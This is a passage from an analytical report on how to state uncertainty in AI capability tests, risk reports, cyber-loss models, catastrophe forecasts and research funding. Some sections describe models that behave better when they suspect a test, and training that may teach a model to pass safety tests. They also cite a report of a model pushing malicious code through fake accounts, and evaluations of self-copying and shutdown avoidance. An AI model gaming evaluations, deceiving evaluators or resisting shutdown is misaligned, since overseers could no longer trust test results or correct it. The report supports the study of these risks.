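A different correction raises the time horizons instead. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym, finds that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. It also finds that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, assuming the errors are mostly unrelated. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much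 as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

But the estimated speed of progress hardly changes. The time it takes for horizons to double moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If people took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double, but horizons would still grow by the same factor from one model to the next. The speed of progress should therefore get a different label from a model's current capability. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend. METR could help settle this by releasing data it already has.

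Some of the variation in completion times would remain however many people METR timed, because people differ. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience but don't know the particular project. An employee who knows the code might finish a "12-hour task" in much less time.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR has since built a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the suite's tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

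Testing people on longer tasks takes more work. Having two professionals attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. If preparing such a suite took a year, models' time horizons would have grown about tenfold by the time it was ready. Uncertainty about a particular model is reducible, but the people who need the answer may be using a much more capable model before the study ends.

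Open-ended tasks are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, although the best recent models were now "borderline above the bar" instead of clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

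Evaluators could ask several experts to grade the same work without telling them whether a person or a model produced it. This would show how much a score depends on the grader, and averaging the scores of more graders would reduce that dependence. Averaging wouldn't settle disagreements about what makes a research idea good, which can take years to become clear.

### From the test to real use

A model may perform differently in ordinary work than in a test. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's finding that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios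 are rough because Naam converted other benchmark scores into METR's units instead of using METR's own measurements, and because the companies' tasks may differ in difficulty. METR gives several reasons to expect a gap, including that its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas real work often depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier decisions.

A test could also understate the danger, because a malicious user can correct the model's mistakes, combine it with other tools and keep trying for months. So evaluators need to test people working with AI as well as AI working alone.

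Active Site's randomized trial, described earlier, tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory biology. Only four of the 77 novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Because so few succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to seven points higher. The result is compatible with AI doubling the success rate, making no difference, or lowering it.

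A similar trial with about 1,100 novices in each group would narrow the interval to about two points either way. Studying steps that more novices complete, such as growing human cells, would be cheaper because a difference would be detectable in a smaller group. Neither trial would settle the risk from newer models, because Active Site tested models from mid-2025. The result for novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists.

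### Models that suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models behaved better in its tests but also showed more signs of suspecting they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or this suspicion explained the improvement.

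A large test can be much less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Out of 600 runs without bad behavior, only about 60 provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its rate of bad behavior in that situation is about 4.9%, so an evaluator who reports 0.5% based on all 600 runs gives a bound about ten times too low. If the model suspects a test in every run, the evaluator learns nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't.

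Evaluators can compare the model's behavior in more and less realistic versions of the same test, or check the results against records of real use. They can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test, since it may not write that down. None of these methods guarantees that the next model won't recognize the improved test. Cotra notes that it is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on the particular tests companies use to measure safety.

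### What METR's reviewers said was missing

In October 2026 METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

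A reader learns much more from this explanation than from the word "low". If the claim rests mainly on limited capabilities, it will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else changes. Any uncertainty in the capability tests, for example from unrepresentative tasks or poor elicitation, also applies to the safety claim. Better evidence about alignment or monitoring could support the claim on other grounds, and would still be useful once models were more capable.

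The reviewers also noted that their evidence was limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but kept their conclusions.

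METR had much more access for its second review in November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research too quickly to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

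Access to evidence removed only some of the uncertainty. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Outsiders could resolve some of their uncertainty by reading that evidence. METR had already read it and was still uncertain because much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least tell where the gaps are.

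### What the risk reports contain

Anthropic's risk reports contain several parts of an uncertainty label, but their overall verdicts combine missing knowledge and chance. The August 2026 report supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four narrower claims. In two of these, Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests. In the other two, it judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately flawed training and on the particular training these models received.

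A reader needs to know how much these four kinds of evidence overlap. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that a model is misaligned, then sees two results that are each five times as likely for a well-aligned model as for a misaligned one. Her credence should fall to about 1% if the results are independent, but only to about 5% if the second repeats the first. Two results may be closer to the second case if the same model could recognize both tests as tests.

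The report's section on limitations comes closer to labeling the uncertainty, because it lists specific unknowns. Anthropic warns that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, that models may suspect tests more often than it thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. An outside team could address the first by spending longer on capability elicitation, and researchers could address the second by training models of several sizes. The last two have no settled methods that would give a confident answer by a given date.

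A risk rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it weakens. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The post also describes an unknown that would have been easy to resolve, but nobody had thought to check. Anthropic discovered that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months, and revised its earlier assessment.

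Training may have taught a model to pass the tests used in a risk report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses this possibility in a separate section. Separating this question from the test results is useful because it needs a different remedy. Running the same tests again would not reveal the problem, but a new test that the company had kept out of training could.

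### A label for the 12-hour estimate

The estimate for Opus 4.6 suits the five-field label proposed earlier because METR and others have calculated how much several sources of error could change it. The table compares two studies that would improve the estimate. The times are guesses, and the costs assume $300 per hour of skilled work and exclude writing new tasks.

| Field | Add longer tasks | Time more people |
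|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Where the model starts to fail on long software tasks | How long the existing long tasks really take people |
| Study | Write 50 tasks of about 32 hours, have two people attempt each, then run the model on them | Have four more people attempt each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and count their failures |
| Time | One year | Three months |
| Cost | About $1 million | About $450,000 |
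| How far the estimate could move | From 12 hours to as few as 5 or as many as 66 | From 12 hours to as few as 5 or as many as 18 |

The range in the first column is the published interval. In the second column, the lower figure uses METR's largest plausible correction for noise in the human times, and the upper figure uses the largest increase ErnestScribbler found after counting failed attempts. METR's central correction would lower the estimate by 30%, while counting failures would raise it by 28 to 47%. Applying both would leave it at 11 or 12 hours, so 12 is still a reasonable rough best guess. However, the two corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply.

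Timing more people is cheaper and faster, but adding longer tasks could resolve more of the uncertainty. Anthropic would have little reason to pay for either study just to learn about Opus 4.6, since newer models have replaced it at the frontier. The new tasks would be more useful for testing later models, as long as those models could not already do nearly all of them by the time the suite was ready. For the claim about sabotage, both studies would address only whether the model is capable of it. Whether the model is inclined to sabotage is a separate unknown that needs its own label, and the study field on that label might have to be filled in with "no settled method" for now.

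## Uncertainty in AI risk models and forecasts

A test can show that an AI model is good at hacking, but a government also needs to know how much damage might follow. SaferAI's model of cyberattacks is meant to turn such test results into damage estimates by multiplying four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage per successful attack. Murray and colleagues published the procedure in enough detail to show where its uncertainty comes from.

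### From test scores to yearly losses

The model covers nine scenarios and grades attackers from level 1, hobbyists, to level 5, the most capable states.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rose the most |
| Level 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rose |
| Level 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rose |
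| Level 3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Rose |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rose |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fell |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rose |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rose |
| Level 5 | Espionage | Fell |

The researchers estimated yearly losses without AI from reports by police, government agencies and security companies. They then divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious software and moving to other machines. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so small improvements compound. If three steps have success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If AI adds 10 percentage points to each, it succeeds 12% of the time.

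The researchers defined three levels of AI capability using two public tests, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. At the baseline level, AI can't solve even the easiest task. The second level is the best AI of late 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. At the third level, called saturated, AI can solve every task in both.

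Nine human experts then estimated what each level would mean for real attacks in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They read descriptions of the tasks an AI could solve and, for each factor, gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. One scenario could require 50 sets of answers from each expert, so a language model playing five different experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

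Each run of the simulation draws every factor from a single expert's ranges, so it never combines one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage. If a pessimist gives high values for everything, the simulation uses those values together in the same run.

### What the spread of losses means

The resulting spread shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss. It leaves out random variation from year to year, which differs greatly between scenarios. Suppose analysts know that phishing succeeds 10,000 times in an average year and costs $10,000 each time, and that sabotage of a large facility succeeds once a century and costs $10 billion. Each causes an average loss of $100 million a year. The loss from phishing in any one year would typically be within about $1 million of this average. The loss from sabotage would be zero in 99 years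 out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

A label on SaferAI's figures should therefore say that the range describes missing knowledge about an average. A government deciding how much money to keep in reserve also needs to know how far losses could differ from that average by chance. Murray and colleagues recognize that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount. They also think that experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating an average.

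In almost every scenario, the spread grew as AI became more capable. Some of this growth is arithmetic, because if AI multiplies every possible loss by five, the spread also grows fivefold, even though uncertainty relative to the size of the losses stays the same. But in the human experts' results for ransomware, extreme losses were still more prominent at higher capability levels after the researchers rescaled the distributions to make them comparable. This makes sense because the saturated level described AI that nobody had yet seen.

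The simulated experts showed no such pattern in the same comparison. They also predicted much smaller increases in losses than the humans did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The ranges for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too narrow, particularly for future AI.

The width of a range can even change the headline figure. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average as:

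average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 1 and a highest value of 10 has an average of 2.3. Narrowing the range to 0.5 to 1.5, with the same most likely value, lowers the average to 1. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This helps explain why the expected loss fell in two scenarios, although the simulated experts also predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. A reader who saw only the lower figures might conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware, when part of the drop came from how a language model represents uncertainty.

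### Why one study would not be enough

Murray and colleagues also calculated how much the distribution of losses would change if analysts learned the value of one factor. All four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty.

Suppose, for illustration, that each factor could be about 2.3 times too high or too low, and that the errors are independent. Their product could then be about 5.2 times too high or too low. Research that determined one factor exactly would reduce this to 4.2, and determining two would reduce it to 3.2.

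This uncertainty is reducible, but calling it that might lead readers to assume that one good study could remove it. A label should list the four unknowns separately, because different people can investigate them. Insurers have records of damage, police and security companies know something about the number of attackers, and researchers can run trials to see how often attacks succeed with and without AI. Much of the useful data already exists but isn't public, since victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Requiring companies to share their records might reduce the uncertainty and cost less than new research.

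Other parts are much harder to study. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which one group of state spies attacks real targets with AI and another without it. A trial also can't test AI that doesn't exist yet, so the range of estimates for future models will stay wide until they arrive, however much a funder spends now.

The published estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Companies and governments can influence both attackers' access and defenders' methods. The researchers suggest adding another factor, the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards.

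### Checking a risk model

Researchers cannot easily tell whether any such model is right. In their report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues list validation as one of the field's open problems. Researchers have not settled how to measure a risk model's quality, how to track its assumptions, or who should do the checking. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but AI systems have too many uses for a similar list.

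The workshop report also separates problems caused by missing data from those caused by institutions or by disagreement about concepts. An uncertainty label could make the same distinction, because more research would solve only some of these problems. If two analysts disagree about which attacks count as "AI-enabled", they need a shared definition, and if a company won't release its data, a regulator may have to require the release.

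AI has improved a great deal since late 2025, so researchers will soon be able to partly test SaferAI's model by comparing its projections with recorded losses. But the projections assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, so losses below the projections might only mean that criminals were slow to adopt it or that defenders reacted well.

Recorded losses also can't be used to test a scenario that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Repeating this for AI would lengthen the list of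 known unknowns, but the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgments, and some events would remain unimagined.

### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

Analysts of cyberattacks can start from a record of ordinary attacks. No such record exists for AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, so analysts often divide that event into conditions and estimate the probability of each. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six conditions and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070. He later raised his estimate to about 10%.

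In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used the same chain but asked what happens when each probability is itself uncertain. Forty-two readers of online forums answered a survey, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

| Condition, assuming that those above it are met | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97% |
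| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 73% |
| Nobody deliberately directs the AI to cause a catastrophe | 63% |
| The AI gets access to something that lets it do great damage | 85% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% |

Multiplying the unrounded averages gives 18.7%. But averages don't show how much the answers varied, and when answers are multiplied, low ones change the result more than high ones. Six answers of 60% give a risk of 4.7%. If one of them changes to 10%, the risk falls to 0.8%, a sixth of what it was. If it changes to 100% instead, the risk rises only to 7.8%.

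Bates had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each condition, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best estimate. Bates recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high than on refining the average.

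### Which average to use

The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds from 5,000 results. To calculate it, an analyst converts each probability to odds (20% is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 probabilities is about 9.6%.

Readers of the essay objected that the ordinary average is the right one for decisions. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the ordinary average is 25% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Out of 1,000 planets in this position, about 250 would suffer a catastrophe, so a gambler who bet on the basis of 9% would lose money. The geometric mean is easier to justify when several people forecast the same event, and it has done well in some comparisons of forecasts. But the essay treats its 5,000 results as possible levels of risk in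 the real world, so the objection is correct here.

A second objection is that mixing answers at random ignores the possibility that someone who is optimistic about one condition may be optimistic about all of them. If an optimist gives 20% for every condition and a pessimist gives 90%, their overall estimates are about 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.8%, because most combinations include several of the optimist's low numbers. SaferAI's simulation avoids this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

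In reply, the essay's author multiplied each respondent's own answers without mixing them. Together with the original results, this gives four possible estimates from one survey:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The choice of average affects the estimate more than the mixing does. The estimate is also sensitive to extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

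The essay's main point, that the distribution matters more than any average, is less vulnerable. In a discussion of the essay, its author compared AI to a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others have 1%. If she knew only the 10% figure, she would buy expensive insurance. Now she should find out who wired the house, then rewire it if it was the bad electrician and stop worrying if it wasn't.

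The comparison works only if AI risk has a similar structure. In the house example, the electrician's identity is missing knowledge, and whether a fire starts in a given year is mostly luck. But it is hard to say what a "true risk" of 3% from AI would consist of. Whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, for example, is a fact that people don't know yet. Knowing all such facts might move the risk close to 0% or 100% instead of leaving it at 3%. The spread in the essay measures differences between 42 people's opinions, which may be a poor guide to what research would find.

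### Changing the structure

The essay kept Carlsmith's structure in nearly all of its calculations, but the structure can matter more than the numbers. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that catastrophe may be the default and that several things must go right to prevent it. If six things each have a 60% chance of happening, the risk is about 5% when all six are needed for a catastrophe and about 95% when all six are needed to avoid one. Adding a range around each 60% figure would not show how much the result depends on the structure.

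Bates's planned second essay, on structure, appeared in 2023 and treats the future as a race between several outcomes. In this model, an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before researchers learn to make AI safe and before some other disaster, such as a nuclear war. In the first essay's survey, the median dates were about 2055 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a model that used only those dates would always put the catastrophe first. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first.

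Allowing the dates to vary lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The second essay used one fixed probability for each condition, so the change came from including time, not from the random mixing critics had objected to. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

Soares's structure raises the estimated risk and the race structure lowers it, so leaving out structural uncertainty may bias an estimate in either direction. The second essay doesn't claim that its model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. Its author found many methods for estimating the numbers but only one published structure for calculating the risk, and thought researchers should build more structures. A label for an estimate based on a chain of conditions could at least report the result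 under two or three structures.

### Forecasters who disagree by a factor of 100

Other researchers have tried to reduce the uncertainty by having forecasters argue with each other. The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who described it with the institute, reports 169 participants: 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, and 89 experts in subjects related to the risks.

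Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024):

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

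The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Researchers can test this, which makes it the most useful kind of open question. But learning the answer to one of the top questions should narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20.

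The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This outcome was broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will transform the world and how well people will adapt. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute traced many of the disputes to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

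Disputes about what present AI can do are easier to settle, as the virology test and Active Site's trial of novices showed. Other disputes are only partly testable. In Bates's survey, respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that an AI with access to something powerful would disempower humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents. Evaluators can test whether today's models escape from a controlled environment, but skeptics and pessimists might both reasonably say that the results show little about much more capable models.

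Anyone labeling the estimates of 20% and 0.12% should therefore mention the available tests and explain that they would probably leave most of the disagreement unresolved. A legislature that waited for the forecasters to agree would probably not have made a decision by 2030.

### Larger and more regular panels

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks a group of experts about AI's progress and effects. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the researchers can see which experts were right and whether the experts change their views on longer-term questions as the answers come in.

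Asking more people is less useful than it may seem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organizations continue their current practices. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these estimates don't contradict a much lower probability of extinction.

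For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not mean that the real risk is almost certainly within that range. With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

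The study does separate out uncertainty that depends on people's choices, which many forecasts mix in with other kinds. The experts gave a second set of estimates for a future in which organizations adopt practical safeguards. For that future, they gave only five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, though they still gave all 24 more than 5%.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

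Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should base policy on any estimate of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or her own judgment, and they argue that none of these is good enough for this risk.

Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to allow such a count. Theory can help estimate the risk of an event that nobody has witnessed. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate how often a giant one occurs. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with the loss of human control, so forecasters rely on judgment. The reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

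The essay also argues that when a government restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, it owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A guess isn't such a justification, even when it is expressed as a percentage. Such guesses may also be too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

One reply is that weak evidence undermines low estimates as well as high ones. A legislature that rejects a restriction because the danger seems remote is also relying on an estimate of its probability, even if the estimate is unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, and that governments should prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Better accident reporting might be such a policy. But a regulator who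 must allow or forbid the release of a particular system has to judge how large the risk is, and a rule that always favors release when evidence is weak could be disastrous if the risk is high.

The two sides are closer on how to publish forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want each forecast to come with a clear account of its method and evidence, and they don't object to private organizations using such forecasts. They also point out that estimates of extinction risk do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence, because the evidence is poor and reasonable people disagree widely. The third part is how much an estimate might change with further study. A government needs to know this before it decides to wait, and the institute's work on disagreement provides at least a rough answer.

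### What a forecasting record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is not enough to justify trusting a forecaster's estimates of rare events without understanding her reasons. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability of 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, a standard scoring method would need about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

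Most of that difficulty comes from having the forecasters answer different questions, because luck then outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 1,000 with true probabilities below 1% would be enough. Exaggeration would be even more obvious for very rare events. If a forecaster gave 1% to 1,000 unrelated events and none of them happened, her estimates would imply only about a 0.004% chance of that result. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but only with far more rare-event questions than most forecasters answer. They would also have to assume that a habit found in forecasts of events such as coups and bank failures applied to AI.

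A forecaster who underestimates a risk can also end up with the better track record. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2%, and another says the chance is near zero. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the second forecaster will then have the better score. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the scores after it happened.

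Both people and AI have strong records on short-term questions. AFP reported that in September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

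Forecasters on short-term questions can learn from recent events and find out within months whether they were right. Neither is possible for a catastrophe by 2100. Agreement between people and AI about that risk would not be strong evidence either, since the AI has learned from much of what the people have written. Forecasters' track records are more relevant to individual steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, such as whether AI will pass a certain test next year.

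The same limit applies to the simulated experts in SaferAI's model. A newer language model might give better estimates than the one the researchers used in 2025, and its record on short-term questions would be some reason to try it. But it would still have to estimate how many criminals will use AI that nobody has built yet, and researchers could check its estimates only after the attacks had happened.

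## Choosing which research to fund

Tests, risk models and forecasts leave far more unknowns than anyone has the money or time to study. An uncertainty label shows which unknowns research could reduce, but a funder also needs to know whether the answer would change anyone's decision. The value of information measures this as the expected improvement in a decision from knowing the answer beforehand.

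### A release decision

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new AI model is dangerous. Without safeguards, releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and releasing a safe one would cause none. Safeguards would remove the harm but cause a loss of 60 units whether or not the model is dangerous. The expected loss without them is 10% of 1,000, or 100 units, so the company should use them. They are worth using whenever the chance of danger is above 6%.

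If the company could find out for certain, it would buy safeguards only if the model was dangerous. Its expected loss would fall from 60 to 6 (10% of 60), so perfect knowledge is worth 54, and no study of whether the model is dangerous can be worth more.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones:

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of danger after it | Best choice | Contribution to expected loss |
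|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the model | 17% | 47% | Safeguards | 10 |
| Clears the model | 83% | 2.4% | Release without safeguards | 20 |

The test reduces the expected loss from 60 to about 30, so it is worth about 30. Two-thirds of the remaining loss comes from the 2% chance that the model is dangerous but passes the test.

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give general formulas for such calculations. Let L(a, θ) be the loss from action a when the unknown facts are θ. E is an average over what the analyst doesn't know, and min means choosing the action with the lowest loss:

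value of perfect information = min E[L(a, θ)] − E[min L(a, θ)]

value of partial perfect information = min E[L(a, θ)] − E[min E[L(a, θ) | φ]]

value of sample information = min E[L(a, θ)] − E[min E[L(a, θ) | Z]]

The first term in each formula is the expected loss from the best choice available today, which is 60 in the example. In the second formula, φ is one of the unknown facts. In the third, Z is the data from a particular study, such as the test above. A funder subtracts the study's cost from its value. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of a medical test, subtracts the cost of delaying a recommendation as well as the money spent on the study. If the AI company's test costs 5 and delays the release by two months at a cost of 6 a month, its net value is about 13.

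The formula for partial information is useful because danger often depends on several facts. Suppose the 10% comes from a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability and a 50% chance that its existing filters would fail to contain it. Learning only about the ability is worth 48, and learning only about the filters is worth 30. Learning both is worth 54, less than their sum of 78, because either study alone would let the company avoid many unnecessary safeguards.

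Two studies can also be worth more together than apart. If the only safeguard were to cancel the release, at a cost of 600, the company would release the model today. A bad result on the ability would raise the chance of danger to 50%, and a bad result on the filters would raise it to 20%. Neither is high enough to justify paying 600, so each study is worth nothing by itself, but the two together are worth 40. A funder who judged the proposals separately would reject both.

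### Reducible but not worth reducing

The company's uncertainty is entirely reducible, because its model either is dangerous or isn't. But the test would be worth nothing if safeguards cost only 10. Even if the test found no danger, the remaining 2.4% chance of danger would mean an expected loss of 24, so the company would pay for safeguards whatever the result.

The variance formula doesn't show whether research would change a decision. Jackson and Johnson's guide shows that the reducible part of the variance is a value of information for someone whose only decision is which number to report and whose penalty is the square of the error. That may describe a forecaster, but it usually doesn't describe a company choosing between two actions. A study may greatly improve the company's estimate without changing its choice. Research that widens a range can also be very valuable if the wider range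 changes a plan.

The value of a test also depends on what people believed beforehand. The same test, with safeguards again costing 60, has very different values for people with different starting estimates:

| Starting chance of danger | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Release without safeguards | 0 |
| 1% | Release without safeguards | 1.6 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 30 |
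| 20% | Safeguards | 5.6 |
| 30% | Safeguards | 0 |

Someone whose estimate is 0.12% would dismiss a test's positive result as a false alarm, and someone whose estimate is 30% would not trust a negative one. Forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe differ about as much. A funder who asked only the most skeptical and the most worried forecasters might hear from both that a test isn't worth paying for, even though it would be valuable to a regulator whose estimate is between theirs.

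Now suppose the 10% is pure chance at the moment of release because it depends on who happens to find the model first. Studying the risk would be worth nothing, since every study would leave the estimate at 10% and safeguards as the better choice. The money should go to safeguards or recovery. For example, a recovery plan that costs 15 and cuts the damage from 1,000 to 300 would have an expected total cost of 45, compared with 60 for safeguards. Research into cheaper safeguards would still be useful because it would give the company better options.

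### Cancer trials and a climate satellite

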